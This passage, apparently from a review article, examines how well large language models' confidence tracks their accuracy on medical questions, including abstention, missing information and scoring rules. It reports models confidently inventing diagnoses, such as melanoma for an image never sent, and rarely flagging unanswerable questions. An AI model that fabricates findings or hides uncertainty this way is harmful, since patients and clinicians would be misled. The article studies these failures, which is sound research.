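| 100% | 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first three have the same expected calibration error (ECE), but only one of them contains any confident errors. The fourth is perfectly calibrated but contains five confident errors.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so the error rate must be at least as large as the ECE. An ECE of 0.1 therefore means that at least one answer in ten is wrong, though not necessarily confidently wrong. The error rate and the ECE are about equal only if the model states nearly 100% confidence all the time, as Gemini seems to have done.

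Mean expected calibration error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine questions may have more debatable answers, but they tested neither explanation.

Some of this spread is luck. With 100 questions per specialty and an accuracy near 90%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3 points between specialties. Even if all 20 specialties were equally hard, a model's best and worst scores would typically differ by about 11 points. Averaging over six models removes only part of this variation, because all six answered the same questions. Gemini's observed standard deviation is 3.3 points, barely above the chance level, while GPT-4o's is 6.5. Some specialties are therefore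 probably harder for GPT-4o, but the threefold difference between skin and preventive medicine is likely an overestimate.

### Which source of confidence works best

On examination questions, a model's stated confidence is usually the least informative guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. In mid-2024, they gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter.

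Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o, but every model's typical stated confidence was 90 or higher. Token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC was 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 (close to chance), 0.61 and 0.70 for stated confidence. Token probability was also better on examinations in Chinese and French, though its advantage shrank for the smallest models on questions from mainland China.

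If a doctor checks only the answers that fall below the best cut-off for GPT-4o's stated confidence, 21% of the checked answers are wrong, and the doctor misses 26% of all the model's errors. With token probability, both figures improve, to 34% and 13%. But the best cut-off for GPT-4o's token probability rounds to 100%, so the doctor would have to check even answers with a probability of 99%, which few clinicians would think to do without being told.

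GPT-4o's Brier scores are much closer together, at 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. A constant confidence of 89%, equal to its average accuracy, would score 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.098, so by this measure GPT-4o's stated confidence was no better than that constant.

Badly calibrated token probabilities can still help identify which answers are more likely to be right. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on examinations in both languages. The ECE of their raw probabilities ranged from 0.242 to 0.486, roughly two to four times the highest figure in the Boie table. On the English questions, which also came from MedMCQA, Qwen got 43.9% wrong. Its error rate was 9.8% on the 20% of those questions where its probabilities were highest.

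The third source, agreement among repeated answers, did best in an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models answered open-ended questions, and physicians graded the replies. With 15 replies per question, agreement gave GPT-4 an AUROC of up to 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for choosing a treatment. Treatment may be harder because several options are often reasonable and the grader accepts only one. Measuring agreement with a numerical similarity score ranked the answers best, but nearly all the scores were between 0.8 and 1.0, which was far too high for them to be used as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching replies ranked the answers slightly less well but was better calibrated.

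Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this comparison to ten open models and 1,810 questions, covering eleven specialties and six types of question. They drew ten replies per question, shuffled the answer options each time, and computed semantic entropy over the options chosen. It did better overall than token probabilities or stated confidence. A rerun with more random sampling shows how far accuracy, discrimination and calibration can come apart:

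| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best AUROC of the ten models but the worst ECE, while Bio-Medical-Llama had the best ECE but the third-worst AUROC. Llama-3.2-3B was wrong more often than right, yet its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as that of a model more than twenty times its size. A likely reason is that a small model's errors are mostly guesses, which change when the answer options are reordered, while a larger model's remaining errors include more consistent misconceptions, which repeated sampling does not detect.

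Results also varied by question type, with definitions the easiest and procedures the hardest. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, had the highest accuracy on procedures (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

The results for speech-language pathology look wrong. All ten models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, scored 31%, compared with at least 87% in each of the other ten specialties. It is hard to believe that GPT-4.1 knows hardly more about the subject than a 3-billion-parameter model, so a fault in the questions or the answer key seems more likely. Such a fault would make a model that was confident and correct count as overconfident. Smaller faults could go unnoticed in any examination set, and they would matter more as models improve, because faulty items would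 make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate confidence from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1. They measured its length and counted self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait", then fitted a formula using these features to 40% of the medical questions and tested it on the rest. In common specialties, the formula performed nearly as well as semantic entropy while using one reply instead of ten. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models. In one version of the formula, however, "Wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1 but correct answers in s1.1, so the formula has to be refitted for each model.

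### Are weaker models more confident?

The early GPT models rarely reported low confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 150 radiology questions and rated their confidence out of 10. GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at 8 or higher for all its wrong answers, and GPT-4 did so for 77% of its wrong answers. This suggests the stronger model's confidence ratings were a slightly better guide to its errors.

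*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with accuracy across 12 models. The study used 655 licensing-exam questions in five specialties, and GPT-4 rephrased each one twice, for a total of 1,965. The rephrased versions add much less information than new questions would. Each model expressed its confidence by dividing 100% among the four options. Models with lower accuracy tended to be more confident when they were right, with a correlation of −0.40. For example, Qwen2-7B was 46% accurate with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o was 74% accurate with an average confidence of 63%.

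The evidence for this finding is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The correlation across the 12 models' averages is about −0.43, and with only 12 points, a correlation at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The reported p-value presumably comes from treating each model's results in each specialty as a separate observation. The pattern also has clear exceptions, such as GPT-4, which was the fourth most accurate model and the third most confident.

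Omar and colleagues also show how much the prompt affects confidence. Five of their 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average confidence below their accuracy. But GPT-4o typically gave a confidence of 90 or more when Bentegeac and colleagues asked it for a single number. Omar and colleagues had models divide 100% among four options, which makes a model assign some confidence to the alternatives. This probably lowered GPT-4o's confidence more than the difference in questions did.

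Lower confidence scores were not much more useful for identifying errors. GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Given the spread that Omar and colleagues report, and assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap, at 5.9 points, and four of the weaker models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

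Other comparisons give mixed results. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses questions designed so that familiar exam patterns don't work, and measures confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree. All the models were overconfident, smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini more so than larger ones such as o1. In the Boie study, GPT-5-nano made a third more errors than GPT-5-mini but had nearly the same ECE. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine, finds that models of similar accuracy can differ threefold in how far their confidence separates right from wrong answers. It measures confidence by the chosen answer's lead over the alternatives, on a scale that varies between models, which may explain part of the difference.

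Nearly every model reports high confidence when prompted for a single number, which would explain most of these results. The gap between confidence and accuracy then grows as accuracy falls, so weaker models are more overconfident even if their stated confidence is no higher than that of stronger models.

### Newer models

The GPT-6 models make far fewer errors, but still make most of them with high confidence. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compares GPT-6 Sol, which states its probabilities in text, with Jev, which outputs a probability for each option directly. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 93.2% of its answers on MetaMedQA, a set of examination questions, and to 71.1% on a harder set of diagnostic cases. It gave a probability that high to 180 of its 237 wrong answers, compared with 48 of 346 for Jev.

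GPT-6 Sol's answers with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41.1% of the time, so a doctor who read 0.85 as "probably right" would be wrong more often than not. Readers who know that accuracy drops sharply below 0.9 can use the drop to identify a small group of answers that badly need checking. On the roughly half of the questions each model was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely, but GPT-6 Sol's were just as good for choosing which answers to trust.

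Models now make hardly any errors on easier examinations. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tests models on what works out at 172 specialty-training questions, in Spanish and in English. GPT-6 Luna got 97.7% right in each language with an average confidence of 92.8% and 91.4%, which makes it underconfident, a notable change from the older models. But it made only four errors in each language, too few to show whether its confidence could help predict future errors. GPT-6 Sol gave 170 of the 172 answers a probability above the study's threshold, and all 170 were right.

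Not all recent models are underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models outside medicine. In a condition with buried evidence, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of them were right. Confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or higher.

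### Explaining reports and reading traces

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested models on the kind of open-ended questions patients ask about radiology reports, rather than on multiple-choice questions. They studied what people ask on Reddit about their reports, then generated 2,000 patient questions from 200 real hospital reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers on a three-point scale, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

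The models' confidence barely tracked the quality of their answers, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.124. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, while GPT-4o mini chose 9 on 84% and Claude chose 9 on 71%. Correlations are bound to be low when nearly all the confidence ratings and most of the grades are at the top of their scales, but a patient would see the same narrow range of ratings. The models did worst on questions about the details of a finding and about how certain a diagnosis was. Answers about diagnostic certainty were fully accurate 82.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% for answers explaining terms.

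Shin and colleagues stress that 129 of 146 clinically significant errors, or 88%, had a confidence of 8 or higher. This sounds less bad when compared with the share of all answers rated that high. For Claude, inadequate answers with a confidence of at least 8 made up 5.7% of all its answers and 5.9% of its answers at that level, so about 97% of its answers must have been rated 8 or above. Only 16 of its 26 clinically significant errors were rated that high. The other ten were among the 3% or so of answers with lower ratings. Checking every answer that Claude rated below 8 would therefore have caught 38% of its clinically significant errors and required reading about 140 of 4,000 answers.

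That result is better than the correlation suggests, although 26 errors is a small number to base a rule on. The same rule would have caught 7 of GPT-4o mini's 113 serious errors and none of Grok's 7.

Models also report nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong when reading electrocardiograms. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT could detect a blocked heart artery. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, while ChatGPT's was 75.1% and 72.7%. Both differences were statistically significant but too small to be clinically useful. Gemini's Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every tracing. ChatGPT scored 0.230, mostly because it stated lower confidence.

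### How doctors compare

Doctors also find it hard to judge when they are wrong. In one experiment, 118 US general internists worked through four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence in their diagnoses out of 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they asked for, so overconfidence made them less likely to seek information that could have corrected them.

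*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, discusses that experiment and suggests that calibration depends on knowledge, because a doctor who does not know enough to diagnose a case also does not know enough to see that the diagnosis is doubtful. This would also explain why models' confidence is often least informative on the hardest questions.

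*Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* found that rheumatologists had the right diagnosis among their first three in 42% of case assessments. On average, they estimated their chance of being right at 61% when the right diagnosis was among the three and 55% when it was not. Omar and colleagues found a similar gap of about six points for GPT-4o.

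*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that internal medicine residents' average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, so more confident residents weren't noticeably more accurate than their peers. This comparison between residents doesn't rule out that individual residents had some sense of their own errors. They rated the cases they got right as less complex and spent less effort on them.

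These results don't show that doctors and models are equally well calibrated. Almost all the internists got the harder cases wrong, while the models in the Boie study answered most of their questions correctly. Calibration nearly always looks worse on hard material, so a fair comparison would have to test both on the same cases.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three dermatologists with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each diagnosed photographs that patients had taken and rated their confidence out of five. When the models rated their confidence at five, Gemini agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%. A five needn't mean 100% certainty, so these figures alone don't prove much. The models' confidence was also only weakly correlated with the dermatologists'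 (0.18 for Claude, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini), which is more telling. A clinic that referred patients only when the model was unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that the specialists found difficult. Doctors' confidence is itself only a rough guide to difficulty, so the models' confidence may correspond to difficulty somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

### What examination questions can show

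Examinations are good for comparing methods because researchers can test several sources of confidence on the same thousands of questions with marked answers. The finding that stated confidence ranks answers poorly has held up across many models, languages and question sets. Specific calibration scores carry over less well to clinical use. An ECE of 0.06 on MedMCQA may not hold in a clinic, where the mix of questions is different. MedMCQA is also public, so the models may have been trained on some of its questions and answers, which would make them more accurate and more confident there than on new cases.

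Multiple-choice questions also leave out part of a doctor's work, because they narrow the possible diseases to four or five and include the right one. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Xi, 2026) describes a test by Rao and colleagues of 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were good at making the final diagnosis but poor at listing the diseases to consider at the start. A model's 90% confidence in option B is relative to the other options listed, so it may be quite reasonable even if the model would never have suggested B unprompted.

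Exam questions are a limited test of how models handle abnormal values, mainly because examiners stipulate the facts. A candidate who wonders whether the glucose meter was faulty loses time and perhaps the mark, so a model can score well on both accuracy and calibration by assuming every value is correct.

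## Confidence when information is missing or no answer exists

Patients, unlike examiners, leave out results, forget which drugs they take and sometimes ask questions that have no right answer. Researchers imitate this by deleting parts of exam questions and conversations. Models often answer anyway, and how much that matters depends on what is missing.

In one example, a 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes is drowsy and vomiting. Her glucose is 520 mg/dL, her blood is too acidic, and her potassium is low, at 2.9 mmol/L. She needs potassium before insulin, because insulin moves potassium out of the blood and a further fall could stop her heart. Small changes to this example produce three kinds of ignorance.

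| What is missing | The case | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | As above, but the model is unsure of the rule about potassium | State a lower confidence, and look the rule up if possible |
| A fact about the patient | The same patient, without a potassium result | Ask for the potassium before advising on insulin |
| A right answer | The same patient, but the question is which of four diabetes tablets will let her stop insulin for good | Abstain from choosing, and explain that no tablet replaces insulin in type 1 diabetes |

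Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the information does not suffice. (A fact can also be present but false, which is a separate problem.)

As with the reported glucose of 800, a percentage doesn't show where the doubt comes from. If 95% of patients like this woman have enough potassium to start insulin safely, a model that recommends insulin with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its advice still endangers one patient in twenty, and a quick blood test would identify those patients.

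### Removing the right option

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran two experiments on 500 MedMCQA questions. The first added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete, but removed no details. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its average confidence from 80.9% to 79.8%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but it also seems a reasonable response, since the questions were unchanged apart from the warning.

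The second experiment replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted that as the only correct choice.

| Model | Accuracy before | Correct abstention after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Wrong with confidence above 80%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
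| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

The share of correct choices fell by 26 to 64 percentage points. Confidence fell by at most 12 points, and for the two small open models it rose. At least one of the LLaMA figures is wrong, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues also report that the model chose a wrong option 79.8% of the time, which is less than the share it got wrong with high confidence.

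This experiment kept all the clinical facts, although the paper's subtitle refers to missing clinical information. The facts were enough to determine the answer, but it wasn't among the options. A model that could determine the answer had to choose between three wrong options and a false statement about the question. That may be why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, abstained less often than GPT-4o. GPT-5's confidence was a better warning than its choices, since it was above 80% for only about a quarter of its wrong choices, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's.

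*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used fairer wording and tested the two kinds of gap separately, on 300 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the correct option was removed, the new option was "None of the other answers is correct". When the patient description was removed, the new option was "There is not enough information to answer this question". The prompt also hinted that such an option might be right. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model still chose a medical answer. The last column shows how often it answered too confidently in a conversation with half a message missing.

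| Model | Right option removed | Patient's description removed | Message cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 22.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 12.7% | 33% |

These models are newer than GPT-5 and did much better, but the choice of questions accounts for part of the difference. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the same models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time when the right one was missing. Removing the patient's description from these questions produced "failures" 86% to 92% of the time, but Afrasyab discounts this result. MedMCQA questions are short, and most can still be answered from the remaining text, so for most of them the deletion doesn't test how a model handles missing information.

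### Asking in a conversation

The last column of the table shows how models handle missing information in conversation, where they have no "not enough information" option to choose. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading rubrics, and deleted the second half of the user's final message. Models from other companies then judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. Opus 4.8, which was worst at noticing a missing option, did best on this test, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from best to worst. Fifty conversations are too few for a firm ranking, but a model's score on multiple-choice abstention seems a poor guide to whether it will ask a patient for more information.

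The deletions were crude. Of the 33 shortened messages Afrasyab examined, 24 broke off mid-word, which makes the gap obvious, and 14 could still be answered. One user, six weeks after giving birth, asked for a three-month plan for mild postnatal depression and reported good support and no harmful thoughts. GPT-5.5 wrote the plan, and the judge marked it as overconfident.

Doctors disagree about such replies too. Of 50 sampled replies, one clinician approved 52% and another 70%. Afrasyab suggests that one clinician may want a clarifying question before any advice, while the other accepts conditional advice with a statement of what is missing. Both would presumably want the test for the woman with no potassium result, but either policy is defensible for a mild complaint.

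*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes seven HealthBench themes, two of which cover this behaviour. Context-seeking covers whether a model notices and asks for important missing details, and responding under uncertainty covers whether it expresses doubt when the situation is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak. An overall HealthBench score combines these with themes such as emergency referral and tailoring language to the reader. On the same 50 conversations, uncut, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of Afrasyab's four models (0.98) and Opus 4.8 the lowest (0.91). When half of the last message was removed, Opus was the safest and GPT-5.5 the second least safe. Different judges graded the two tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model can clearly get a near-perfect overall score and still not ask for missing details.

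### Confidence as the facts come in

In a real consultation, a doctor learns facts one at a time and should adjust their confidence accordingly. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) presented 583 cases from three collections as dialogues or reports without answer options, revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of each. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis at every stage, and the researchers computed the confidence in each diagnosis with up to 27 existing methods. Accuracy rose roughly linearly as more of the case was revealed.

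GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with its accuracy across the six stages, with a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three collections. But correlation doesn't measure calibration. If accuracy climbed steadily from 10% to 60% while confidence climbed from 90% to 95%, the correlation could be 1 even though the model was grossly overconfident throughout. Stated confidence was also much worse at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 at best.

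Agreement among repeated answers can be a misleading measure of confidence when information is missing. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia all fit, so the answers should vary. But the model outputs flu almost every time because it is biased towards common diseases, and this agreement counts as high confidence.

Their own method, MedConf, compares the patient's story with what the disease should look like:

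1. The model proposes a diagnosis.
2. A search retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical texts, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and converts the result into a confidence from 0 to 100.

For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model proposes appendicitis. The fever supports this diagnosis, but the patient hasn't mentioned several decisive symptoms, so its confidence is only 30.

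MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and it beat the best existing method by 0.02 to 0.11 in all six combinations of model and collection. Ren and colleagues then simulated consultations in which the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

| Source of confidence | Average length (utterances) | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
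| Sampling consistency | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was high too early, so the questioning ended before the model had gathered much information. MedConf shortened the consultation by about seven utterances compared with asking the model for its confidence as a percentage, but both methods led to a correct diagnosis in 36% of cases, which is poor.

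Ren and colleagues conclude that confidence in medicine should reflect whether the information is complete as well as whether the diagnosis is right. Calibration already partly accounts for missing information. If appendicitis is the right diagnosis for 30% of patients who report those three symptoms, then 30% is the right confidence, however much information is missing. MedConf's list of missing symptoms is more useful than its confidence score, because it shows what to ask next.

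Halevy, Ghate and colleagues (2025), in *Med-CAM*, tested whether a model's confidence depends on the patient at all. The model answers once with the patient's details and once with "N/A" in their place. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the first answer, s₁, s₂ and so on are those of the second, and m is the length of the shorter answer, the score is

r = (1/m) Σ P(tᵢ) / P(sᵢ).

A score of 1 means the model was, on average, as confident without the patient's details as with them, in which case it should abstain. The method needs token probabilities, and Halevy and colleagues tried it only on small Llama and Qwen models. It could catch errors that a percentage conceals, where the model is confident because of how the question is phrased and would give the same answer for any patient.

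### Images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without providing the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When asked to describe and diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. Heart attack and melanoma were among its common diagnoses.

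*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined which diagnoses models invent and for which patients. The prompts asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole. Some gave the patient's age, sex and race, and others gave no description. Three models responded to 11,700 such prompts. The university's summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), reports that the models refused 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis the other 18%.

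The 18% is an average across models with very different rates. Vohra's detailed results imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis about half the time, Claude Opus 4.7 about 4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 1%, so roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses came from GPT-5.4. The prompts also falsely stated that one image was attached. A model that accepted this was partly relying on the user's claim, though it still had no image to diagnose from.

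Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", but refused all 100 times when he asked about a "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies to young Black patients with a chest X-ray. Melanoma is more common in older white people and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models' answers may partly reflect real differences in risk, but that doesn't justify the diagnoses. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma, so without a picture even an older white man's mole is very probably harmless.

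In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered a disease in the separate diagnosis field. A person reading the whole reply would see the caveat, but a hospital program that copied only the diagnosis field would put a suspected melanoma into the record, unless its designers had made it keep unknown results marked as unknown.

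### Questions with no right answer

MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer. *Jev in Medicine* describes its 1,373 questions, each of which offers four medical options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The right answer is a medical option for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" for 115 and "I don't know" for 162. The last group includes 100 questions about a fictional organ, the Glianorex, and malformed questions, some of which refer to a missing picture.

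| Model | Prompt | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warned that some questions may be unanswerable | 44.4% to 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Also asked for its confidence and whether it needed more information | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Same as for GPT-4.1-nano | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Plain | 8.6% |

The GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 results come from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026). GPT-6 Sol is the newest model in the table and among the worst at recognising unanswerable questions, although it got 94.6% of the answerable ones right and recognised 73.9% of the cases where "None of the above" was correct. The prompt probably explains most of this. Asking GPT-5.5 whether it needed more information may have given it a hint, and a plain warning raised GPT-4o's result more than tenfold. Models can evidently recognise many unanswerable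 questions but usually point them out only when the prompt raises the possibility.

The questions about the invented organ are open to challenge. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes putting one of them to ChatGPT and then asking "could you be wrong?" The reply identified the question as hypothetical and explained how the answer was reached by analogy with real diseases. Answering an exam question about an invented organ therefore doesn't necessarily show a belief that the organ is real. The marking is also strict. Jev got no credit for choosing "None of the above" on 38 of the 100 Glianorex questions, although that seems a sensible answer about treatments for an organ that doesn't exist. The 52 questions on which it picked a medical option are more worrying.

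A cleaner test would change only the evidence, without using trick options or imaginary organs. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses invented cases with two competing diagnoses and varies the amount and quality of the evidence favouring one of them. A model's confidence should fall as that evidence becomes scarcer or weaker.

### How scoring can teach guessing

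Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always scores higher on average, even when p is 1%. A developer who uses such a score to train a model or choose between versions will favour guessing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of training, because nearly every training question has an answer and little in training rewards abstaining.

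The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that it explains how real models behave is indirect. GPT-4o's improvement after a warning fits the argument, since a model that simply could not spot unanswerable questions would have gained little. Image tests create a similar incentive. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when given no images, so a model can get most of its usual score by describing images it has not seen.

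Even MetaMedQA partly discourages models from admitting uncertainty. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, scores it by accuracy alone. "I don't know" earns a point on the 162 unanswerable questions. On the other 1,211, a model that can't determine the answer gets zero for saying so, the same score as for choosing a dangerous drug.

A model that abstains too often is useless, and some scores hide this. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question on MetaMedQA would catch all the unanswerable ones but have an accuracy of 11.8%. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) found a milder case outside medicine, in which one method refused 98% of unanswerable questions but did poorly on the answerable ones because it refused indiscriminately. Leaving abstentions out of the accuracy calculation hides the problem further. Halevy and colleagues chose the threshold for their r score that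 gave the highest accuracy on answered questions, as long as the model answered at least three, so a model could score very well while answering only three questions.

The remedy is to extend the bet that Ghosh and colleagues used, in which passing was free, so that both errors have a price. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost w and an abstention cost a. Answering with confidence p earns p − w(1 − p) on average, so a calibrated model should answer when

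p > (w − a) / (1 + w).

A higher w makes the model more cautious, and a higher a makes it more willing to answer. Here are three invented models on 100 questions, 20 of which have no answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers | Score if w = 3, a = 0.2 | Score if w = 1, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | 4 | 52 |
| Abstains selectively | 68 | 7 | 25 | 91% | 42 | 48.5 |
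| Nearly always abstains | 3 | 0 | 97 | 100% | −16.4 | −45.5 |

The first model ranks highest on plain accuracy, and the last ranks highest on accuracy among answered questions. When errors carry a heavy penalty and abstentions a light one, the selective model does much better. Always answering is slightly better if errors matter less and an unanswered question is a real burden, as it might be for someone who can't reach a doctor. No single pair of penalties suits all of medicine, so a test should state the ones it uses and include them in the prompt, since a model can't take into account penalties it hasn't been given.

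This scheme still treats asking for a fact as abstaining. For the woman with no potassium result, suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. The threshold is then 90%, so a model that is 95% confident in insulin should answer at once, for an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. If it asks for the potassium first, with 0.1 points deducted for the delay, and then answers correctly, it scores 0.9. Asking is better, but a confidence threshold would never lead the model to ask, however well calibrated it was. The model would also have to estimate how much the potassium result might change its answer.

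## Recognising abnormal results and acting on them

Suppose the laboratory does return a potassium result for the drowsy young woman with diabetes, and it is a true 2.9 mmol/L. To help her, a model has to get through a chain of four links:

1. Find the 2.9 among the rest of her results.
2. Compare it with a limit. The reference interval for potassium starts at about 3.5, so 2.9 is low.
3. Weigh it for this patient. A well person with the same result may need only tablets and another test, but insulin would push hers lower still.
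4. Advise potassium before insulin, in hospital, now.

If a model gets each of four steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right about 81% of the time (0.95^4). Each step also needs a separate test, because a model can name a danger correctly and then give advice that ignores it.

### Finding a number and comparing it with a limit

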